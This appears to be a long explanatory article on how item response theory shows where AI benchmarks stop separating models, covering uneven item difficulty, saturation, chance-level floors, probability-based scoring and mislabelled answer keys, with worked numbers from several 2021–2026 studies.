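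Part of the decline comes from the choice of statistic. An ordinary correlation measures how well a straight line fits, but the steeper the items, the more curved the relationship between ability and score. In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, Lord (1954) argued that the paradox needs to be discussed using a correlation that allows for curves. With such a correlation, the paradox still occurred, but under fewer conditions. Lord also thought that people greatly overestimated how often it affects real tests.

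The correction can't remove the paradox entirely, because people tie in the extreme case and no curve can rank people who have the same score. The paradox arises because, as the slopes rise, the total area under the test information curve grows, but more and more of it lies at ability levels that few people have.

The remedy is to spread out the difficulties as the slopes rise. If 100 perfectly sharp items all had different difficulties, they could sort test-takers into 101 groups, instead of the two they produce when all the difficulties are the same. A benchmark maker who selects items for high slopes and checks only the reliability of the result could therefore make a ranking worse without any warning.

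### How widely current benchmarks spread their items

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, measured the spread of difficulty in 25 benchmarks. For most benchmarks, they ran 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters and gave each model up to 32 attempts at every item. For tests of AI agents, they used published results from 15 to 66 models. They estimated difficulties mainly with the Rasch model and rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1.

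They report two main statistics. The mismatch is the average distance the items would have to move to be evenly spread. The largest gap is the widest stretch of the difficulty scale with no items.

| Benchmark | Subject | Items | Mismatch | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | School science | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
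| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |

Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.1, and eight had a gap of at least 0.1. The five largest gaps in AIME 2024 together covered half the scale. A small benchmark is bound to have gaps, but HumanEval had a wide one despite its 164 items.

A large mismatch can distort comparisons between models. Sun and colleagues prove that the distortion is at most the mismatch multiplied by how fast the gap between the two models changes with difficulty. For example, if one model's lead changes steadily by 20 percentage points from the easiest items to the hardest, its overall lead on MATH-500 would be within about 3.3 points of its lead on evenly spread items. An even spread is only a default, though, and Sun and colleagues say that evaluators who know which difficulties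 matter to them should aim for those instead.

They also show that if a model improves only on items within a certain range of difficulty, and that range fits inside a gap, then in the worst case no number of repeated runs can detect the improvement. This is true, but under the Rasch model, which they use to estimate difficulty, an AI model whose ability rises becomes more likely to solve every item, including those on either side of the gap. With a slope of 1, an item half a unit away from a model's ability still provides 94% of its peak information, so a gap one unit wide loses very little information. The gap in the split benchmark matters because it is four units wide and the items have steep slopes.

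The theorem matters most when training gives a model a skill that helps with some items but not with others of similar difficulty. Adding items inside the gap would help detect such a skill, provided they test it. Sun and colleagues built BenchFill, a tool that uses a language model to rewrite existing items until their estimated difficulty falls in the middle of a gap. On eight benchmarks, adding three items reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. They also used BenchFill to expand AIME 2024 from 30 to 50 items, and people checked the new ones.

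The rescaling hides whether the items' difficulties are close to the models' abilities, and a ranking depends on that. On a scale from 0 to 1, a benchmark with evenly spread items looks ideal even if every item is too easy for the models under test. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) puts item difficulty and model ability on the same scale, using the answers of 1,000 models to MMLU's 14,042 questions. The difficulties run from −5.00 to 7.12, but the abilities only from −2.02 to 3.14. If the hardest item had a slope of 1, the best model would have a 2% chance of solving it.

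MMLU appears to cover a far wider range of difficulty than the models need, but some of that range may come from items that provide little information about any model. The analysis uses the two-parameter model, which has no floor for guessing, on a test with four options. If every model guesses on an item and a quarter get it right, the fit can reproduce this only with a nearly flat curve and an extreme difficulty. For example, a slope of 0.2 and a difficulty of 5.5 give an average model a 25% chance. The difficulty estimates are stable, with a correlation of 0.99 between two separate groups of 500 models, but both groups would share this problem.

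### Where Humanity's Last Exam is most precise

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Its makers kept only questions that AI models of the time couldn't reliably answer. Despite this filtering, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) found in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* that the exam is not most precise for the strongest models.

Sharma and colleagues gave the 513 multiple-choice questions without images to 37 models, from small ones such as Mistral-7B to Claude Opus 4.7, and kept the 29 models with usable answers to at least 95% of the questions. All 29 failed to solve the same 85 questions, so the researchers fitted the two-parameter model to the other 428. Test information peaked at an ability of −0.35, close to where most of the models were, and fell sharply above 0, where only the two or three strongest models were. Claude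 Opus 4.7 ranked first, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6.

A hard benchmark can still measure the best models imprecisely. Average accuracy on the 428 items was only 17%, but many of the right answers came from models well below the best. In an earlier version of the analysis, which Sharma and colleagues wrote as a Stanford course project, the hardest items tended to have lower slopes. Engineering questions were a partial exception to the general pattern because 69% of their information lay above an ability of 0, but there were only 18 of them, and they had the lowest typical slope of any subject.

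However, the location of the peak is uncertain. The analysis estimates two parameters for each item from only 29 answers, of which about five are right on average. Between 14% and 26% of the slopes came out above 5, depending on the random starting values, and Sharma and colleagues capped them at 5. An item with a slope of 5 provides 25 times as much information at its peak as one with a slope of 1, so a few dozen items with doubtful slopes can determine where the whole curve peaks. Sharma and colleagues report that the peak moved between random starts.

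The ability estimates show signs of the same instability. Their ranking correlates at 0.86 with the ranking by accuracy, which is rather low for two scores computed from the same answers. GPT-4o's estimated ability is also unusually low, with a wide margin of error.

Leaving out the 85 unsolved items also lowers the curve at the top by an unknown amount, and the analysis covers only about a fifth of the benchmark. Most of the other questions ask for a short written answer. Lucky guesses are much rarer on those questions, so they may well be more informative about strong models.

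This student project is therefore a reason to check the benchmark's precision for the strongest models, but it doesn't prove that the precision is poor. Information can fall from its peak and still be high enough to tell these models apart. The standard error at their ability level would show whether it is, but estimating that reliably would take more strong models than the pool contains.

*GIM* (2026) describes another benchmark, with 820 tasks that combine several kinds of thinking. The strongest configuration tested had an ability of about 1.63, and many of the tasks are more difficult than that, so the benchmark has room to measure better models. How precisely it ranks today's best models depends on how many tasks have a difficulty close to 1.63.

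### Measuring information over a band of ability

An evaluator usually cares about a range of models, such as those a company might buy, rather than a single level of ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* proposes averaging test information over a chosen range of ability. The study introduces ProofGrid, a set of tasks in which models write, check or complete formal proofs.

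For the two-parameter model, the average over a band from θ₁ to θ₂ has a simple form:

average information = Σ a × (P(θ₂) − P(θ₁)) ÷ (θ₂ − θ₁)

Here P(θ₁) and P(θ₂) are the chances that a model at each end of the band solves an item. An item contributes a lot if models at the top of the band usually solve it and models at the bottom usually fail it. Dividing the total by the number of items makes benchmarks of different lengths comparable.

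These numbers are hard to interpret on their own, so the study also defines a score from 0 to 1. The score is the average information divided by the highest value possible with the same slopes, which would occur if every item's difficulty were at the middle of the band. The three invented benchmarks score as follows.

| Band | Measure | Narrow | Split | Even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | Average information | 76 | 12 | 33 |
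| −1 to 1 | Score from 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 1 to 3 | Average information | 12 | 38 | 28 |
| 1 to 3 | Score from 0 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

In ProofGrid, a task in which models check proofs scores 0.93 for abilities from −0.7 to 0.7, the range that contains the mid-tier models, but only 0.21 for very weak models, from −1.9 to −0.6. A task in which models write proofs for Tseitin formulas, an especially hard family of logic problems, scores 0.85 for abilities from 0.9 to 3.1 but is useless for ranking weaker models, since most of them solve almost none of the problems. ProofGrid as a whole covers a wide range of models through tasks that each cover part of it. However, the study fits each of these tasks separately, so an ability of 1 on one task doesn't mean the same as an ability of 1 on another.

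The score from 0 to 1 measures only whether the difficulties suit the band, because it takes the slopes as given. A benchmark of 100 items with a low slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0 would score 1.00 for the band from −1 to 1. Its average information would be 6, compared with 76 for the narrow benchmark, and a typical standard error would be 0.40 instead of 0.11. An evaluator choosing between benchmarks should also compare their average information.

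A benchmark's average information can also hide a weak spot. The split benchmark's information averages 25 over the band from −2 to 2 but is only 7 in the middle.

The opposite can happen when a benchmark provides plenty of information about a range of ability that contains no models. On the Tseitin problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro has an ability of about 3 and the runner-up, Gemini 3 Pro, about 1.5. Most of the items that at least one model solved have difficulties between these two values. These items clearly separate Gemini 3.1 Pro from the rest, but they help much less in ranking the other strong models, even though the band score counts them in full. Calculating the standard error at each model's own ability avoids both problems, but even those standard errors would be approximate because the estimates come from only 24 models.

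## Ceilings and floors: when strong or weak models become indistinguishable

Every benchmark stops distinguishing between models at the high and low ends of the ability scale. Strong models solve nearly all the items, so their scores cluster just below the maximum, while weak models solve almost none and cluster at zero or at the chance level. Models in the same cluster may still differ greatly in ability, and changing how the benchmark is scored can sometimes reveal those differences.

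### How many benchmarks no longer separate the best models

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 widely used text benchmarks. For each one they took the five best published scores and compared the gap between first and fifth place with an estimate of its noise:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n )

saturation index = e^(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the highest and fifth-highest scores, and n is the number of items. The index is 1 if the top five models tie, and it approaches 0 as their scores spread out. It was at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high saturation, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those.

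Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable score. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that maximum, they call the benchmark stagnated. A stagnated benchmark can recover when a new kind of model arrives. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a series of tests built from unfamiliar puzzles, as an example in conference slides about the study.

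The index doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. On a 1,000-item benchmark where first and fifth place are one point apart, the index is 0.97 when scores are about 95% and 0.99 when they are about 30%. The figure of 29 therefore counts benchmarks on which the leading models score close together, whether or not they have mastered the task.

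The index's formula also divides by √n instead of the n used in the ordinary standard error. This unusual choice treats a benchmark of 10,000 items as if it had 100. The table applies the formula to invented benchmarks of different sizes on which the first and fifth models always score 92% and 88%.

| Items | Gap in ordinary standard errors | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
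| 10,000 | 9.4 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 29.9 | 0.06 |

With 10,000 items, the gap is more than nine ordinary standard errors, so the choice of questions almost certainly didn't cause it. Yet the index is 0.41, which the researchers class as moderate saturation. With 1,000 items, the gap is three standard errors, but the benchmark still counts as highly saturated. An index of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of about 1.9 ordinary standard errors on 100 items, which is close to the usual threshold for significance, but 6 on 10,000 items.

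Akhtar and colleagues chose √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the ordinary formula would give the largest ones very low values. Some discount is reasonable, since leaderboards differ in their prompts and grading, and adding items doesn't remove that noise. But that doesn't imply a square root, and estimating the noise directly would be better. When the researchers replaced √n with n, the benchmarks kept much the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of five categories. The order is therefore fairly dependable, but the count of 29 depends heavily on the formula and would have been smaller with n.

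The same choice affects one of the study's main findings. Akhtar and colleagues report that benchmarks with more items are less saturated, even after accounting for other properties, and they recommend larger tests. As the table shows, the formula would produce this pattern even if the top scores were equally spread out on large and small benchmarks. Larger tests are still a good idea because they reduce sampling noise, but at least part of the reported link comes from the formula itself, not from how benchmarks age. A cleaner test would remove n from the formula and check whether the leaders' scores are further apart on larger benchmarks.

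The other factors had weak effects. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this difference was not statistically significant on its own. Private test questions made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had them, so the study could have detected only a very large benefit. The comparison of answer formats is more informative because it includes 28 benchmarks with fixed options and 31 with open-ended answers. The two groups were about equally old and saturated. Item response theory predicts something similar, because strong models rarely need to guess, so removing the options does little to separate them. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.

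The study drew its benchmarks from developers' reports up to November 2025, and models have since reached the ceilings of some much harder tests. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a 2026 model, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, 99.9% on the third version of ARC-AGI, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. ExploitBench therefore can't measure further progress unless its makers add harder items.

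### HellaSwag's years at the frontier

The best benchmark for separating strong models one year may no longer separate them a few years later. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, investigated which of 29 language datasets could still measure progress. They trained 18 models, saved each at five stages, and fitted the three-parameter model to the resulting 90 sets of answers.

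For each item, Vania and colleagues calculated the "locally estimated headroom", the rate at which the chance of success rises with ability, measured at the ability of the best model at the time, ALBERT-XXL-v2. An item has little headroom if the best model is almost certain to solve it, or if even a somewhat better model would almost certainly fail it. They compared datasets using the item at the 75th percentile of each one.

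HellaSwag, Quoref and MC-TACO had the most headroom, while SNLI and MNLI, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, were largely saturated. On HellaSwag, the sentence-completion test, RoBERTa, another strong model of the time, scored 84.1%, compared with 95.6% for people. But across the 22 datasets with human scores, headroom correlated at only 0.21 with the gap between RoBERTa and people, so a benchmark's distance from human performance was a poor guide to whether it could separate the next models.

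An item's headroom depends on the ability of the best model, so it changes when a better model appears. Suppose an item has a slope of 2, no guessing and a difficulty equal to the best model's ability. At that ability, the chance of success rises at a rate of 50 percentage points per unit. If a new best model is two units stronger, the rate at its ability is 3.5 points per unit, so the item has lost 93% of its headroom.

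Vania and colleagues tested the stability of their headroom values by refitting their statistical model without the four strongest AI models. The new values correlated at 0.96 with the originals, which suggests that the results could still hold after a modest improvement in AI models. Five datasets' values changed noticeably, including HellaSwag's.

AI has advanced by many such steps since 2021, and HellaSwag is now mainly useful for weaker models. It had the second-lowest average difficulty of the 11 benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues analysed, and researchers commonly use it to track small models' progress during training.

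Some of the remaining errors on HellaSwag are also weak evidence about ability. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) gives examples of items on which better models tend to do worse. In one, with a discrimination of −0.49, a weightlifter has raised a barbell to her chest. Three of the four continuations have her lift it over her head, and one of those adds that she then drops it. Items like this put the practical ceiling below 100%, so a benchmark can stop separating strong models before their scores reach 100%.

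### A tie on benchmarks and a 17-point gap at work

Two frontier models that look equal on benchmarks can perform very differently on other tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on work its own employees do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. People grade the results against a rubric, a list of things an employee's work would have to get right.

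In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks in November 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Yet the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

One possible explanation is that Epoch's tasks are harder than most benchmark items. Under the Rasch model, success rates of 65% and 82% imply a difference in ability of 0.9 units. On items so easy that the weaker model solves 98% of them, the stronger one would solve 99.2%. The gap would shrink from 17 points to about one, and a few errors in the answer key could hide it.

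The models may also have different strengths that average out on the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down for the two models' predecessors, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 overall, and Fable 5.1, which scored 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, three points below Fable 5.1. Two models with opposite strengths can have the same average and still differ widely on tasks that favour one of them.

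Fable 5.2 doesn't come first on every set of hard professional tasks, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain its lead on Epoch's. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though they judged it poor at software engineering. A difference in skills is the more likely explanation, although Epoch's tasks may well be harder too.

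Noise could also account for part of the gap. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models just 11 tasks in an earlier round, in October. Suppose the November round was about as large, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the average gap would then be 7.5 points, so a gap of 17 points would be only slightly above the threshold for significance. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65% in the October round.

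### Partial credit

Epoch's results also show how even the strongest models can score at the floor. None of the six models in the November round met the standard for employees, so all six would have scored zero if the graders had marked each piece of work only as acceptable or unacceptable. The rubric reveals the 17-point gap because it gives partial credit.

Partial credit in effect replaces one very hard item with several easier ones. Some of these are closer to the models' ability, but they may not be the parts that matter. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% may reflect success on the easier rubric items and doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to doing the job.

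In one reported experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a text budget, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Such a report could earn points for structure, analysis and charts even though its main conclusion is wrong. Partial credit can show which of two failing models produced better work, but a user still has to look at what each one got wrong.

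The rubric also has a ceiling. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

### Why weak models score at chance

Small models often score near the floor on standard benchmarks, because most of those benchmarks have become harder as frontier models have improved. Weak models score close to zero on tests that ask for a number or a working program, and close to chance on multiple-choice tests, where guessing makes the small differences between them much harder to detect.

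Suppose one model knows the answers to 2% of the items, another knows 4%, and both guess among four options on the rest. Their expected scores are 26.5% and 28%. Guessing shrinks the gap from 2 points to 1.5, but it increases the noise much more. If the two models' answers are otherwise unrelated, the expected gap reaches the usual threshold for significance with about 6,800 items, compared with about 560 without guessing.

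Items that are too hard can hide a difference between two models that the rest of the benchmark would reveal. The first section showed that items on which two models agree don't change the evidence about which is better. But when two models guess among four options, one is right and the other wrong on 37.5% of the items on average, and these random disagreements add noise to the comparison.

If two models are expected to score 60% and 54% on a 600-item benchmark, the gap is 2.1 standard errors, which is just significant. Adding 600 items on which both models guess reduces the expected gap to 1.6 standard errors, so doubling the benchmark's length makes it worse at separating these two models.

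*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that shorter tests can work better for small models. Developers choosing training data can't afford to train a large model on every candidate dataset, so they train small ones, compare their scores and hope that the order holds at larger sizes. In the study, a selection of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects predicted the order of the large models better than the full test, by 2.6 percentage points. For another benchmark, AutoBencher, selecting six topics improved the predictions by 5 points. The researchers chose these subjects and topics because they separated small models well relative to the noise, so a selection for frontier models would probably look different.

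The multiple-choice format can create a floor by itself. When the prompt asks for a letter, a model has to find the right answer and match it to its letter. A small model may instead tend to pick one letter, and a model that always answers "B" will score about 25% if the right answers are spread evenly over four letters.

Evaluators can avoid this by using a completion format. They place the text of each option after the question, calculate the probability the model assigns to it, and count the most probable option as the model's answer. Since longer texts tend to be less probable, evaluators usually adjust for length. This format helps when a model has the relevant knowledge but can't handle the option letters. It doesn't help when the model falls just short of picking the right option, because each answer is still scored only as right or wrong.

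### Scoring the probability of the right answer

Suppose one model gives the right option a probability of 10% and another gives it 34%, but both give a slightly higher probability to a wrong option. Right-or-wrong scoring gives both models the same score, zero. An evaluator with access to the probabilities can use them as the score instead.

For answers longer than a single letter, Heineman and colleagues used bits per byte:

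bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the right answer) ÷ length of the answer in bytes

A lower number of bits per byte is better, and a byte is roughly one character of English text. If a line of code is 40 bytes long, a model that gives it a probability of 2⁻⁸⁰ scores 2 bits per byte, and a model that gives it a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, scores 1. Neither model has a realistic chance of writing that line, so both would fail the item, but the second is much closer by this measure.

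Heineman and colleagues applied both kinds of scoring to models trained on 25 different collections of text. They measured signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores divided by the average score, and noise as how much a model's score moved between versions saved near the end of training. On the science test ARC Challenge, for example, the accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters varied by up to 1.7 points across its last 30 saved versions.

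The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio for models with 1 billion parameters. It also gives the share of pairs of text collections that models with 150 million parameters rank in the same order as the larger models. Random guessing would get half of the pairs right.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Pairs in the right order, usual score | Pairs in the right order, bits per byte |
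|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55% | 80% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93% | 93% |
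| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

On the two mathematics tests, the usual scores of small models ordered pairs no better than chance. Scoring the same models in bits per byte ordered most of the pairs correctly. The change made little difference on ARC Easy, where the usual score already worked well, and none on PIQA, despite ample room for improvement. Bits per byte ordered more pairs correctly than the usual score on 90% of the 30 benchmarks.

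The paper defines these percentages by comparing small and large models on the same measure, so a result of 90% on Minerva MATH means that small models' bits per byte predict which larger models will have better bits per byte. It doesn't establish that those larger models will solve more problems.

Bits per byte also depends on the probability a model assigns to one particular answer. On a programming task, a model gets no credit if it would write a different but equally good program. A model could also improve its score by learning how solutions are usually phrased, without getting better at finding them.

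In a second test, Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict the score of a model with 13 billion parameters. Bits per byte reduced the error for 73% of the benchmarks. For GSM8K, the error fell from 39% of the true value to 6%. But it rose from 8% to 28% for SQuAD, a reading test, and from 4% to 19% for Jeopardy, a set of quiz questions. The usual score already had a high signal-to-noise ratio on both tests, so bits per byte had less room to improve it. However, TriviaQA, another quiz test, also had a high ratio and still improved on every measure.

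### "Emergent" abilities as a floor effect

Floors are one source of a long dispute about whether AI models acquire some abilities suddenly. Heineman and colleagues cite earlier work on "emergent" capabilities, which found benchmarks where only models trained with a great deal of computing power scored above chance. They also cite researchers who question whether accuracy is the right measure, because all-or-nothing scores can hide smoother improvement.

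For example, suppose a task has ten steps that succeed or fail independently, and a model must get every step right.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Scoring only complete solutions would show almost no progress between the first two rows and then a rapid rise, while giving credit for each step would show steady progress throughout. If the weaker models all score near zero, all-or-nothing scoring can't show whether they are improving.

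The rapid rise is still real. A model that completes 90% of the steps fails the whole task about two times in three, and a user who needs a finished solution gains little from a partial one. But a flat line near zero is weak evidence that an ability is absent, and a sudden rise from it is weak evidence that the ability appeared all at once. To check, an evaluator needs easier items or a finer score that can separate the models scoring near zero.

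### When only some models reveal their probabilities

Probability scores could conveniently lift small models off the floor in a ranking that also includes frontier models, but they aren't available for many of the best models because some companies don't release them. Models that reason at length before answering are also a problem, because the probability of the right option immediately after the question doesn't determine their final answer.

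Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combine probabilities and right-or-wrong answers in a single two-parameter model, where the usual formula gives the expected response to an item. A language model's response can be any number from 0 to 1 if it provides probabilities, and is 0 or 1 otherwise. For the same expected value, a response between 0 and 1 never has a larger variance than a right-or-wrong answer, so it usually gives a more precise estimate.

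Takayama and Shimizu tested the method on simulated models that answered 100 items. When they started with 100 models with right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 more models with right-or-wrong answers. But when they started with 100 models with probabilities, adding some with right-or-wrong answers at first made the estimates worse, because the method gives the noisier answers equal weight. The size of these effects depends on how much the simulated probabilities vary, which Takayama and Shimizu chose rather than measured.

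They then applied the method to MMLU, using probabilities for about 6,500 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and right-or-wrong answers for 79 models from HELM, a benchmark collection from Stanford University. Twenty-two models appeared in both sources, and their estimated abilities tended to be higher with the right-or-wrong answers.

Most of this difference probably comes from the scoring. A model that gives the right option a probability of 60% on every question has an average probability of 60% but an accuracy of 100%. When Takayama and Shimizu counted only the most probable option as the model's answer, the accuracy was much closer to HELM's. The remaining differences varied in size and direction across models and subjects.

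A ranking that scores small models by the probability they assign to correct answers, and frontier models by accuracy, would favour the frontier models even if both scores were on the same scale. Training that makes a model more confident can also raise its average probability score without changing any of its answers, provided the model is right often enough. Probability scores are safest for comparing models tested in the same way.

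An analysis of answer probabilities can't recover differences between models that the probabilities don't contain. Takayama and Shimizu fitted each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, using data that consisted almost entirely of probabilities. The average slope was 1.93 in high school government and politics, where only 5 of the 193 items had a slope of zero, but 0.16 in high school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 items did. Success on the zero-slope items had no positive relationship with the models' estimated ability. The leaderboard's method requires a model to choose an option without working anything out first. Many of the mathematics questions need a calculation, so a model that could solve them on paper may do little better here than one that couldn't.

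## Hard items that do not separate: wrong answer keys and more than one ability

An item whose difficulty matches the ability of the best models can still fail to rank them. The item may be faulty. For example, if its answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly lose the point. Or the item may be sound but depend on an ability the rest of the benchmark hardly measures, so the model that is better overall isn't better on this item. Either problem lowers the item's discrimination, and a low discrimination value alone doesn't show which problem the item has.

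### How a wrong answer key reverses discrimination

Suppose the answer key for a four-option item lists a wrong option as correct. A model that knows the right answer gets no credit, while a model that guesses at random gets credit a quarter of the time. More able models are more likely to know the answer, so the chance of credit falls as ability rises.

| Ability | Chance of credit, right key | Chance of credit, wrong key |
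|---|---|---|
| −2 | 26% | 25% |
| −1 | 34% | 22% |
| 0 | 63% | 13% |
| 1 | 91% | 3% |
| 2 | 99% | 0.4% |

If abilities in the pool are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, credit on this item correlates with ability at 0.47 under the right key and −0.23 under the wrong one. The negative correlation is weaker because, as ability increases, the chance of credit can fall by only 25 percentage points under the wrong key but can rise by 75 under the right one.

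For hard items, the difference is much smaller. If the item's difficulty is 2, the correlations are 0.15 and −0.06, because most models are guessing, whichever key is used. With 100 models, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.1, so a hard item with a correct key can easily look like one with a wrong key. On open-ended questions, the only sign of a wrong key may be that every model fails, since weak models rarely match the wrong key by luck.

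Reporting only a model's accuracy assumes that its total score captures everything its answers reveal about its ability. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove that under this assumption, the Rasch model must hold and every item must correlate positively with the total score, which is why a negative correlation is suspicious.

Experts checked nine benchmarks for faults by reviewing the 50 items in each that correlated worst with the rest. In the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 items had clear faults. Some had wrong keys or ambiguous wording, while in others the grading program marked answers incorrectly. For one question in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Such a grader has the same effect as a wrong key if the stronger models tend to use the format that it rejects.

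### The four-parameter model and the forced-ceiling test

The three-parameter model from the section on item response theory has a floor for guessing, but it assumes that a strong enough AI model will always succeed. The four-parameter model adds an upper limit, d:

P = c + (d − c) × logistic(a(θ − b))

Psychologists introduced the limit to allow for careless mistakes by very able people. If d is 0.95, even the most able test-taker fails the item 5% of the time. If d is 0, the formula becomes c × (1 − logistic(a(θ − b))), which falls from c to zero as ability rises. With c at 25%, this is the curve of the wrongly keyed item in the table above.

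Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this into a test for mislabelled items. They fit each item twice, once with d forced to 1 and once with d forced to 0, and compare how well the two curves explain the answers:

score = average log-likelihood with d = 0 − average log-likelihood with d = 1

A positive score means that a falling curve fits the answers better than a rising one. An alternative is to let the program estimate d and pick out the items with low values, but more than 12,000 of the 19,164 fitted items had an estimate above 0.999, so d could hardly rank them. The program can also settle on a poor estimate. It gave one mislabelled item a d of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, although a falling curve fitted that item better.

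Wrong labels could also distort the ability estimates used to detect them. Land and Bikel therefore first estimated abilities from the 16,300 items on which success correlated reasonably well with accuracy on similar items, then held those estimates fixed while fitting each item.

Their data covered 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three were multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics: GPQA Diamond and versions of MATH and GSM8K. The other four were preference benchmarks, in which a model picks the best of two or more responses to a request.

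Of the 200 items with the highest scores, 95% were mislabelled. Some simpler methods came close. Choosing the items that the ten most able models missed most often gave 91.5%, and choosing those with the lowest correlations gave 88%. Choosing the items with the lowest slopes in an ordinary two-parameter fit gave only 72.5%, so a flat curve is a much weaker sign of a wrong label than a falling one.

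The 95% figure depends on who decides that an item is mislabelled. Reviewing about 20,000 items by hand was impractical, so GPT-5.4 supplied the reference labels after reading other strong models' arguments for and against each benchmark label. In effect, the test finds items whose labels strong models reject, and another strong model judges whether those models are right. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing it hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but that doesn't rule out a bias that strong models share. Land and Bikel read the most suspicious items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed a label when the choice was a matter of taste. The 95% also excludes items that GPT-5.4 classed as matters of taste.

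Nearly all the evidence comes from the preference benchmarks. Only 32 of the 874 items with a positive score came from the science and mathematics tests, although those tests supplied about a third of all the items. Many of the others came from RM-Bench, which sometimes labels a one-sentence summary of a recipe as better than the full recipe with quantities and steps. The result is good evidence that the method finds labels like these, but weaker evidence that it would reach 95% on a graduate physics test.

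The test can give a positive score to an item whose key is correct. Land and Bikel counted all of GPQA Diamond's labels as correct because experts wrote and checked the questions, yet six of the 165 items had positive scores. On those items, weak models answered almost at random, while stronger models tended to choose the same plausible wrong option. A wrong key can produce the same pattern of answers, so a positive score is a reason to review an item, not to relabel it.

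The method also needs results from many models. Among the 100 most suspicious items, precision was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. Its warnings will be much less reliable for someone with results from only a few frontier models.

### Why faulty items matter more near the ceiling

As models improve, they solve more of the sound items but still lose credit on the faulty ones, so faults cause a growing share of their apparent errors. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have wrong keys, and models get no credit on those 30. The wrong keys then cause 10% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 70%, and all of the apparent errors of a model that scores 97%.

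| Sound items solved | Errors on sound items | Errors on faulty items | Share of errors from faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 388 | 30 | 7% |
| 90% | 97 | 30 | 24% |
| 97% | 29 | 30 | 51% |
| 99% | 10 | 30 | 76% |

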